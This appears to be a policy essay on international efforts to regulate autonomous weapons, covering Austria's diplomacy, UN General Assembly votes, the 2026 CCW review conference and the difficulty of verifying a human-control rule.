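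Austria has also backed voluntary rules. In a 2025 submission on military AI in general, it listed its endorsements of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the "Blueprint for Action" from the REAIM series of conferences on military AI, and the Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. Austria and Germany co-chair the Political Declaration's working group on oversight. Supporting these declarations is consistent with seeking a weapons treaty, because they cover many uses of AI that the treaty would leave out, including decision-support systems. However, opponents of a treaty can cite the same declarations as evidence that voluntary rules are enough.

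### Vienna and the General Assembly

Because the Convention's parties decide by consensus, a majority cannot force negotiations to start. Austria has therefore tried to build support elsewhere. It hosted an online conference on human control in September 2021 and a much larger one in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, with more than 1,000 participants and delegates from 144 states. Alexander Schallenberg, then foreign minister, called the arrival of autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", referring to the physicist who led the development of the first atomic bomb. Computer Weekly reported that other ministers warned that a lack of political will among key powers was a major barrier.

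The Vienna conference was a forum for debate rather than negotiation, and Austria issued the summary in its own name as host. By May 2025, 40 states had associated themselves with the summary, just over a quarter of those that had attended, so attendance was a poor measure of agreement. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone also held regional conferences, which drew in governments that rarely speak in Geneva.

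Austria's other main forum is the UN General Assembly. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026), Kmentt, Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, gives three reasons. First, more than 60 UN members have not joined the Convention, and the gaps are especially large in South-East Asia. These states will still be affected, because autonomous weapons will be cheap and will spread easily. Second, the expert group has concentrated on the laws of war and largely left aside human rights, criminal law, proliferation and the danger of escalation. Third, Assembly resolutions let a large majority of states tell the expert group what they expect of it.

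Austria and ten other states, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Switzerland, presented the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, a year after 70 states had made a joint statement. The Assembly votes on such texts twice, first in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in plenary. In committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023. Support fell to 161 states in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), both by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Support rose again on 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on UN documents.

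| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | States should hold informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | The expert group should finish its set of elements |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | The Convention's parties should move to negotiations |

Plenary totals differ from committee totals because some delegations miss one of the two votes. In 2023 the General Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 in favour, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The five votes in favour gained since the 2024 committee vote came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the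 UNGA*.

Support in committee has barely changed in four years, even though the requests have become more demanding. Calling for negotiations commits a government to considerably more than letting the Secretary-General collect opinions, so keeping about 160 votes for the stronger text is a gain for Austria. The United States voted for the first resolution, but in October 2026 it was one of the five states against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus.

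The 2024 resolution set up consultations, which took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. At least 96 states took part, and Reaching Critical Will reports that most of the states and campaign groups there strongly supported a binding instrument. Several wanted an outright ban on weapons that target people or that nobody can operate with meaningful human control. The meeting could not take decisions, but it allowed states outside the Convention to question the chair of the expert group directly.

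### Who supports a binding treaty

Voting for one of these resolutions does not commit a state to joining a treaty, and campaigners' counts show the difference. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Only a little over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and 66 of those were parties to the Convention, just over half of its 128 members. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the campaign counted 98 states halfway through the November conference, but this figure combined states that supported a binding instrument with states that were only open to negotiating one.

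The states ready to negotiate include some important military powers. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states when it called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper on behalf of a larger group, with the backing of Austria, France, Germany and Pakistan. These states offered to negotiate within the Convention but did not commit themselves to any particular ban.

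Britain was more cautious. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, it called the Convention "uniquely suited" to the subject and asked for a mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus on the elements text, according to a United Nations transcript. In 2024 Australia opposed both a binding instrument and a parallel process outside the Convention, as Stop Killer Robots (2024) noted in its overview of states' submissions. Japan wrote the same year that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part.

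The United States has preferred voluntary rules under both Democratic and Republican administrations. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that an American official in Geneva rejected a binding instrument in December 2021 and offered a non-binding code of conduct. Russia objects to new restrictions of any kind. It told the September 2026 meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for preventive limits and expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with the laws of war.

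China's position is less clear. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, much like Austria's two-part plan. But China described an unacceptable weapon by five features: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, adding an off switch would make it acceptable, and few armies would want a weapon that meets the full description. In September 2026 China supported the continuous development of rules and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, without saying that the result should be binding. It abstained in committee the following month. China can therefore present itself as open to a ban without accepting one that would restrict its forces.

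India voted against the first resolution in 2023. It has argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the Convention is the right place for the discussion. It was not among the five states that voted against the 2026 resolution, but this does not show that it now wants a treaty. Because India and Pakistan are rivals, a protocol that bound Pakistan but not India would struggle to win support in Pakistan.

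### Rival mandates for the November conference

By September 2026 nearly everyone agreed that the expert group should continue, but they disagreed about what it should do next. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the elements text was "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had forced last-minute changes to wording that the group had developed over three years. Austria still wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiations, and said that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining issues.

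In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), a report from Geneva, describes a plan for 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol due at the parties' annual meeting that year. The seven states listed no specific prohibitions, which was a sensible tactic because opponents could not object to a particular ban and could reject the mandate only by refusing to negotiate at all. But even a successful proposal would not have guaranteed any of the bans Austria wants.

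Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador and the designated chair of the committee on the issue, released a compromise on 23 October. He also wanted a draft protocol but allowed an extra year (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, then began closed consultations with other missions in Geneva.

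In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States responded that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. The expert group would write a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031.

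The objection that treaties are hard to revise has some force, since a rule about sensors could be out of date within a few years. It is weaker against the kind of treaty Austria proposes, which would specify what people must understand and limit rather than name particular technologies. States can also attach technical guidance to a binding treaty and update only the guidance. Governments can apply a non-binding document immediately, but they can also abandon it just as quickly.

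| Mandate | Result | Timetable | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft by 2028 | 30 over two years |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Document of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 20 over two years |

### The review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026

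António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the week with a video message to delegates from more than 120 states. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the ICRC had jointly asked states to conclude such a treaty by 2026, a date Austria called appropriate in its 2024 submission. By the time the conference opened, meeting that deadline was impossible, and the realistic aim was to begin negotiations.

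Delegates devoted much of their attention to procedure. On the eve of the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. Australia (2025) had already protested about attempts to shut out observers in November 2025, on behalf of 49 other states, including Austria. The ICRC and campaign groups also attend as observers, so a restriction could have silenced some of the best-informed advocates of a treaty.

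Russia raised procedural objections during the week, according to Jurist, and argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. The United States pressed for voluntary norms. The parties at the review conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, could not agree on the opening part of a final declaration, and did not formally review the Convention. The final document does not record who objected or why, which makes it easier for states to avoid defending a veto in public.

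The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late. The parties endorsed the elements text and gave the expert group two more years to produce an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put those laws into practice. The group will also consider whether the laws need to be further codified and developed. In its 2028 report, it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

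The group now has to write the instrument itself, a step beyond the 2023 mandate, under which it only formulated elements of one. But the parties left out the word "negotiate", and the new mandate gives opponents of a treaty two opportunities to block one. They can refuse to recommend a protocol in the expert group or refuse to adopt it at the 2028 meeting. If the group cannot agree on the instrument's legal form, the parties will have no recommendation to act on, so opponents could block a treaty without having to defeat a finished draft.

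The group will meet for 20 days in total, fewer than under any of the rival plans. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the parties hold their annual meeting in November. The UN estimates that ten days of meetings will cost $348,700. Delegates spent much of a week in September on the order of the words "control" and "human judgement", so 20 days is not long for a complete text unless governments do much of the work privately beforehand.

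Reactions differed mainly over what the conference could have achieved. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. She called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more pessimistic view. Switzerland defended it as a significant step forward and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had settled for talking about the weapons for a fourteenth year.

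The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it thought the large majority in favour of negotiations was a strong signal. In a working paper for the conference, it had already identified two bans for negotiators to take up, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. These are essentially the two bans Austria wants. The expert group had adopted neither, and the new mandate does not require the group to consider them.

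The result falls short of what Austria had asked for in September. The group will draft a text, which is more than another round of discussion, but the states that oppose a binding treaty have conceded nothing about the text's legal force. Austria has gained a 2028 deadline and an agreed starting text. If the drafting fails, it will be harder to claim that the group lacked a mandate to draft.

### A treaty outside the Convention

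States that want a treaty can pursue one without waiting for every other state to agree. They could call a special conference under the Convention, negotiate among themselves, or ask the General Assembly to organise negotiations with majority voting, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Kmentt was one of the architects of that treaty, so Austria knows the procedure well.

The route under the Convention is the least familiar. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and all states may attend. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots pointed to this option in August 2026, when 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, one more than necessary. The majority would be lost if two of them changed their minds, and they had offered only to negotiate, not to override Russian or American objections. Article 8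 also leaves the conference's decision-making rules open to dispute, and opponents would surely insist on consensus there too.

The landmine treaty is the most encouraging precedent for negotiating outside the Convention. In 1996, the Convention's parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban, and Austria wrote the first draft. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. More than 160 eventually joined, although the United States, Russia, China and India never did. Trade in the mines almost stopped, and some states outside the treaty also cut back on using them.

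The history of cluster munitions resembles the present situation more closely. In October 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the Convention's third review conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch reproduces their paper in *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. Four of those states were also among the seven that made the proposal on autonomous weapons twenty years later. The 2006 conference did not agree, and Norway started a separate process within months. The *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, lists 107 states that took part in the final conference in Dublin, which adopted a ban in May 2008. About a year and a half passed between the proposal and the ban, which is less time than the expert group now has to write a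 text of uncertain status.

The outside process also influenced the Convention, whose parties agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions in November 2007, once the other talks were well under way. The major producers then sought a weaker protocol that would have regulated the weapons without banning them all. Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed the *Draft Alternative Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) to replace the chair's text, and the negotiations collapsed that November. An outside treaty can thus lead reluctant states to negotiate without making them accept its standards.

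Several differences make these precedents less promising for autonomous weapons. Campaigners cannot yet point to a record of civilian casualties like that of mines and cluster bombs. Mines and cluster bombs were also old weapons that many armies thought they could replace, whereas armies are still finding uses for autonomy and fear falling behind. Britain, France and Germany joined both earlier treaties, but their support for a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention is much less certain, since all three have emphasised working within it.

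The war in Ukraine has made some European governments less willing to give up weapons that Russia keeps. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine treaty since 2025, and Lithuania has also left the cluster-munitions treaty. Few of the treaties' members have left, but the withdrawals show that states may abandon a ban when they fear invasion. The same fear would make drones that can find their own targets tempting to these governments.

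The best argument for keeping negotiations in the Convention is its membership. The Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the expert group, has pointed out that the 128 parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. Russia and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution and China abstained, so a treaty among willing states could, for example, restrict Japan but not its most heavily armed neighbours. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. It is not neutral on this question, because it can veto anything in the Convention, but its objection does suggest that it would ignore a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

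However, major powers can belong to the Convention without accepting a protocol. Even if consensus produced one in 2028, each state would decide whether to join, as with the protocol on blinding lasers. The comparison is therefore between a protocol weak enough for the United States and Russia to allow, which they might still not join, and a stronger treaty that they would almost certainly reject. A treaty outside the Convention could cover policing, drop the word "lethal" and include Austria's two bans. It could also affect producers that stayed out. If autonomous weapons become as cheap and common as Kmentt expects, many future buyers will be states with no arms industry to protect, and a ban that they joined would shrink the market.

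If supporters started separate talks now, opponents could use them as an excuse to do nothing in the expert group. Waiting until 2028 without an alternative would be worse, because any party could then block a protocol without consequence and propose another two years of talks. Judging by the cluster-munition talks, supporters should prepare a draft and find a host in the meantime, so that negotiations begin elsewhere if those in Geneva fail. They would also have to decide how much the treaty should cover. A treaty limited to unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people would not affect missile defences and might attract more states than a full set of rules. But to join, the countries on Russia's border would have to renounce autonomous weapons that attack infantry, shortly after deciding that they could not do without mines.

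## Whether a human-control rule can be verified, and whether it must be

A government that gives up autonomous weapons will want to know whether its rivals have done the same, but many specialists doubt that treaty parties could verify compliance with a rule on human control. Some supporters of a ban largely agree. ICRAC (2018), a group of academics that campaigns against these weapons, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

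### The sceptic's argument

An inspector can't tell from an armed drone's hardware whether an army is complying with a treaty that requires a person to control each attack. The rule concerns how the army uses the drone, and the same aircraft could attack under remote control or by itself. The physicist Jürgen Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that only the control software would differ. Sometimes even the software is the same, because autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely, as Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*.

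The inspector then asks to read the code. The army will probably refuse, since the code could reveal how the drone recognises targets and how an enemy might fool it. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes letting inspectors examine only the software that controls the use of force. That would be less intrusive, but technicians could still upload a different version after the inspector leaves. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will not attack autonomously.

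Examining a burnt truck after an attack would not show the inspector whether a person or the drone chose it as a target. An exploding drone usually destroys much of the evidence, and advanced military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves to keep it from investigators. The army that launched the drone may have complete records of the attack, but it has strong reasons to keep them secret.

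The sceptics' conclusion that states should not adopt the rule also depends on the premise that a ban is worth having only if its parties can check compliance. That premise is much easier to dispute than the practical difficulties of verification, which are real.

### The Libya case

The best-known attempt to establish whether an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns fighting near Tripoli in March 2020. A UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described the fighting in a report to the Security Council, sent with the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel wrote that the Turkish-backed government's forces drove back fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down the retreating fighters and their supply convoys. It said the users had programmed the autonomous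 weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

The panel described what the weapons could do without a link to an operator, but did not establish whether the link was off during any particular strike. Newspapers nevertheless reported that robots might have killed people on their own for the first time. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reproduces the panel's passage with an analysis from The Verge, a technology news site. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The government's forces also used howitzers and rocket launchers in the offensive, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to one drone.

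Remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. That was enough for the panel's main task, because bringing the drone into Libya broke the embargo however it was aimed. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* treats the breach of the embargo as certain, but finds it impossible to say whether the attack was autonomous. Wreckage could prove the breach because an embargo concerns where a weapon is, whereas a human-control rule concerns how someone used it.

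The testimony was no more conclusive. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industries, denied that the drone attacked autonomously and said that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said an operator had to press a button. But STM had advertised on-board machine learning for use against targets including a "vehicle, person etc.". UNIDIR considers both manufacturers' boasts and users' denials unreliable. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn reduced the dispute to whether one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people, a question nobody has publicly answered.

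If the link was off, an investigator applying a human-control rule would also have needed to find out whether someone had already chosen a particular convoy, or only an area and a type of target, and what that person knew about who else was on the road. A drone sent after one chosen convoy would fall outside paragraph 25 of the elements text even if it finished the attack on its own.

Libya was a hard case, however, because nobody had a treaty obligation to record the strikes or answer questions about them. The episode is good evidence that outsiders cannot establish from wreckage and interviews whether a human controlled a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence about what they could learn from a state that had agreed to keep records.

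### Why missiles and nerve agents were easier to count

Arms inspectors have dealt with lookalike weapons before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Inspectors could therefore tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the launch canister. This difference was physical, so it could not be changed through software.

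Chemical weapons are also physical, so inspectors can weigh a stock of nerve agent, take samples and watch its owners destroy it. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes rows of centrifuges, whereas Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, it finds only two major ones since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. States have since abandoned the European treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, all of which are easy to count.

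The nearest equivalent for AI would be to monitor the computing centres where companies train large models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. Large centres are hard to hide, but a targeting model can be trained without one. A small image detector might use 3 × 10¹¹ operations to process a picture, and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 60 million pictures would then take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single chip sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that in about six days. The EU's AI law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, almost 200,000 times as many.

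These figures are rough, but a monitoring system designed for the largest models would miss the small one even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand. A munition that compares radar signals with a stored library may need no machine learning. Monitoring large computing centres could reveal more about the big models that armies use to plan strikes, but those models propose targets and are not autonomous weapons by themselves.

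### Four treaties and their records

Many arms treaties have no verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. Others provided only for consultation, or for reports that nobody checked. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. These figures show that states often accept unverified limits, but they don't show whether states comply with them. The records of individual treaties are more useful for judging compliance.

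| Treaty | What is checked | By whom | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nothing routinely; states exchange yearly reports, though many file none | No inspectorate; a party can complain to the UN Security Council | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Nothing | Nobody | No confirmed use of a banned weapon in battle |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | Yearly reports on stocks, destruction and mined areas | Other parties and campaigners | More than 55 million mines destroyed, a few breaches, five withdrawals |
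| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declared stocks, chemical plants and alleged use | A permanent international inspectorate | All declared stocks destroyed by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons as a member |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the sceptics' best example. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people under cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. A draft protocol that would have added inspections failed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. Wan and colleagues see a close parallel with military AI, which also relies on civilian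 technology and can easily be repurposed.

The Soviet breach shows that a great power can cheat for nearly two decades under an unverified ban, but it is weaker evidence that the ban left states that complied worse off. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, largely because it saw little military use for them. Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would probably have been just as large, and other countries might have started their own.

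The protocol on blinding lasers has a much better record, but blinding lasers were easier to ban. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, they were relatively easy to define and investigators can readily prove their use. Eye doctors could examine the victims. Users of autonomous modes, by contrast, are likely to conceal them. The protocol also required armies to give up very little, so its record supports unverified bans mainly where armies have little reason to cheat. Even so, China told the UN in 2024 that a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons should follow the protocol's example, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024).

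The landmine treaty allows a soldier to set off a Claymore mine by remote command but forbids rigging it with a tripwire so that the victim sets it off. Parties may keep these mines if they use them only on command, and some have reported modifying theirs to prevent victim activation. This is a close precedent for allowing a drone under human control while banning its autonomous mode, but the comparison is imperfect because a software setting, unlike a tripwire, isn't visible.

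Most checking under the Mine Ban Treaty relies on states' own reports and on researchers who compare them with evidence from the ground. The parties can send a fact-finding mission but have never done so. In 2013 Yemen admitted that its forces had laid mines in breach of the treaty, after journalists and campaigners had reported the casualties. Mines remain in the ground for years, so a breach is hard to conceal for long.

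The recent withdrawals had little to do with verification. The five countries that left all border Russia, which had never joined, so better inspections among members would not have reassured them. They gave notice in the summer of 2025, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine could not legally withdraw during a war, so it declared its obligations suspended. The five governments left publicly instead of making mines in secret, which suggests that they took the rule seriously even though it was unverified.

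Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes, but its air force later dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns. Chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon, so an inventory could not have shown how Syria meant to use it. International investigators still attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, using samples, munition fragments, witnesses and flight information. Even under the strictest of the four treaties, then, it was difficult to verify compliance for a material whose legality depends on its use, and investigators had to rely on evidence from attacks that had already happened. Those attacks left chemical traces, whereas an autonomous strike may leave nothing to distinguish it from one under remote control.

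### Whether an unverified ban is worse than none

Altmann supports a ban but thinks it needs verification. He argues that if one side secretly kept forbidden weapons, it could inflict a fatal defeat on a more honest partner. Fearing this, even governments that intended to comply might hide some weapons as insurance, and everybody would end up cheating.

Software makes this fear worse because a state could comply for years and then remove human control on the first night of a war. Arms-control specialists call a sudden move out of treaty limits "breakout". Building a nuclear weapon after leaving a treaty takes months or longer, but an army with 100,000 remotely controlled drones might load new software in days.

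How badly cheating would disadvantage a compliant state depends on what the treaty lets that state keep. If the treaty allows remotely controlled drones, the compliant state has much of the hardware it would need to respond. If the treaty bans only use, it could also have tested software ready. A ban on development would leave it further behind. Reaching Critical Will reports that a draft discussed in January 2026 would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures, and that some participants called this a loophole. Such an exception would reduce the compliant state's disadvantage, but it would also give a cheating state an innocent explanation for its laboratories.

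A cheating army could also hardly rely on an autonomous mode it had never tested or taught its soldiers to use, and realistic exercises create witnesses and records. Large-scale use in war is harder to hide than a single strike. If each autonomous strike independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaving usable evidence, the chance of at least one piece of evidence after 100 strikes would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. In reality the chances would not be independent, since an army that destroys one set of records will probably destroy them all.

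Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the US Senate in 1988 that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant breach in time to respond. By this standard, verification can be effective even if it misses a few strikes, terrible as they may be for the victims. The requirement to detect breaches in time is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons, because evidence that arrives after 100 strikes may come too late to affect the battle.

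Opponents also object that a ban would burden countries unequally. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes how some countries worry that they would stop while others carried on and caused more harm. The burden would probably fall hardest on countries with a free press, independent courts and inquisitive parliaments, where a secret programme is most likely to be exposed. The objection is weaker against a narrow ban, because these countries would give up less.

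Altmann notes that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext to avoid opposing arms control openly. Verifiability was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999. American scientists published studies of the technical questions in 2002 and 2012. But better monitoring alone does not produce political agreement, and the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

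Those who favour a ban even without inspections expect it to work partly through stigma. Wan and colleagues write that the treaty on cluster munitions has done real damage to users' reputations, but they do not measure this damage, and both Russia and Ukraine have openly used the weapons. Stigma also requires knowing whom to blame, and the Libya case suggests that users of autonomous drones could deny using them. Stigma may work better against manufacturers, who have to tell customers what a weapon can do. In countries that had banned autonomous attacks on people, a company would find it hard to advertise a weapon that could carry them out.

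A ban can also change what armies buy and what suppliers agree to provide. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the alleged wording of a contract between OpenAI and the US military, which bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Such a clause prohibits very little where no law or policy requires human control. If a country joined a treaty and wrote the requirement into its own law, the clause would restrict its army even without foreign inspectors.

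Domestic law also applies to people who know how a weapon works. The landmine treaty requires its parties to punish violations, including with criminal penalties. If a treaty on autonomous weapons did the same, an engineer told to remove the requirement for a human command from a drone's software would have a legal reason to refuse, and a court could demand records that no foreign inspector would see. This would help little in a country whose courts do what the government wants.

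The laws of war require commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, even though no inspector checks in advance that they will. Armies train soldiers to follow this rule and sometimes prosecute those who break it. A duty to control each attack is more like this rule of conduct than like a limit on the number of missiles.

Whether a ban needs verification therefore depends largely on its purpose. If the aim is to protect civilians and keep someone responsible for each attack, complying is worthwhile even when the enemy cheats, just as sparing prisoners is. If the aim is to prevent an arms race or accidental escalation, each state benefits mainly from other states' restraint and has good reason to demand proof of it. The sceptics' premise holds for much of the security argument for a ban, but not for the arguments about law, responsibility and dignity.

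### What states have said about verification

Governments have discussed verification surprisingly little, as Altmann noted in 2024. He also quoted a US national commission on AI, which concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons "is currently technically unverifiable" and recommended research into how it could be verified. The main opponents of a treaty have argued more often that existing law is sufficient than that a treaty would be unverifiable.

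*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of states' views, lists several modest proposals. A treaty could require regular national reports, a process to monitor implementation, and measures to investigate suspected violations and provide redress. Other proposals include registering and tracking the weapons, and voluntary steps to build confidence. The summary also notes that no rule obliges states to publish the outcome of their weapons reviews. A state can therefore approve an autonomous weapon without disclosing how it reached that decision.

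Little of this entered the drafting. In January 2026 one participant in the consultations complained that the draft had borrowed from the cluster-munitions treaty but left out its reporting and transparency duties. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella. That wording would be even harder to verify, because good faith is a state of mind. When the chair summarised the agreed elements in September, he mentioned accountability but no inspections or reporting system, according to the United Nations transcript. If each state chose its own form of human control, as Russia prefers, states would have no common standard for checking one another's compliance.

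The political conditions for inspections are also poor. Wan and colleagues attribute the inspection systems of the 1970s through the 1990s to a rare period of mutual trust and shared vulnerability. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries no longer inspect each other's missiles, so they are unlikely to allow inspections of their targeting software.

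### Which rules would be easier to check

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the easiest rule to verify because, as Altmann notes, bomb bays, machine guns and missile mounting points are visible from outside. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Any realistic treaty will therefore allow remotely controlled drones, and inspectors will have to distinguish them from autonomous weapons that look the same.

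A ban on weapons that target people looks easier to verify than a human-control rule. Inspectors could check whether a system has a target profile for people, rather than how much thought an operator gave to a strike. Brochures, test reports and training data might show whether it does, as STM's advertising did. Twelve of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states in 2024 mentioned the need for such a ban, by Stop Killer Robots' count.

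Finding software that detects people on board a drone would not prove that it could trigger a strike. Most general-purpose image detectors can recognise people, and a remotely controlled drone may use one to highlight them for its operator. The absence of such a capability would be more informative, since a munition that carries only a radar receiver cannot recognise an infantryman. For drones with cameras, verifying the ban would still depend on establishing whether a person chose the target.

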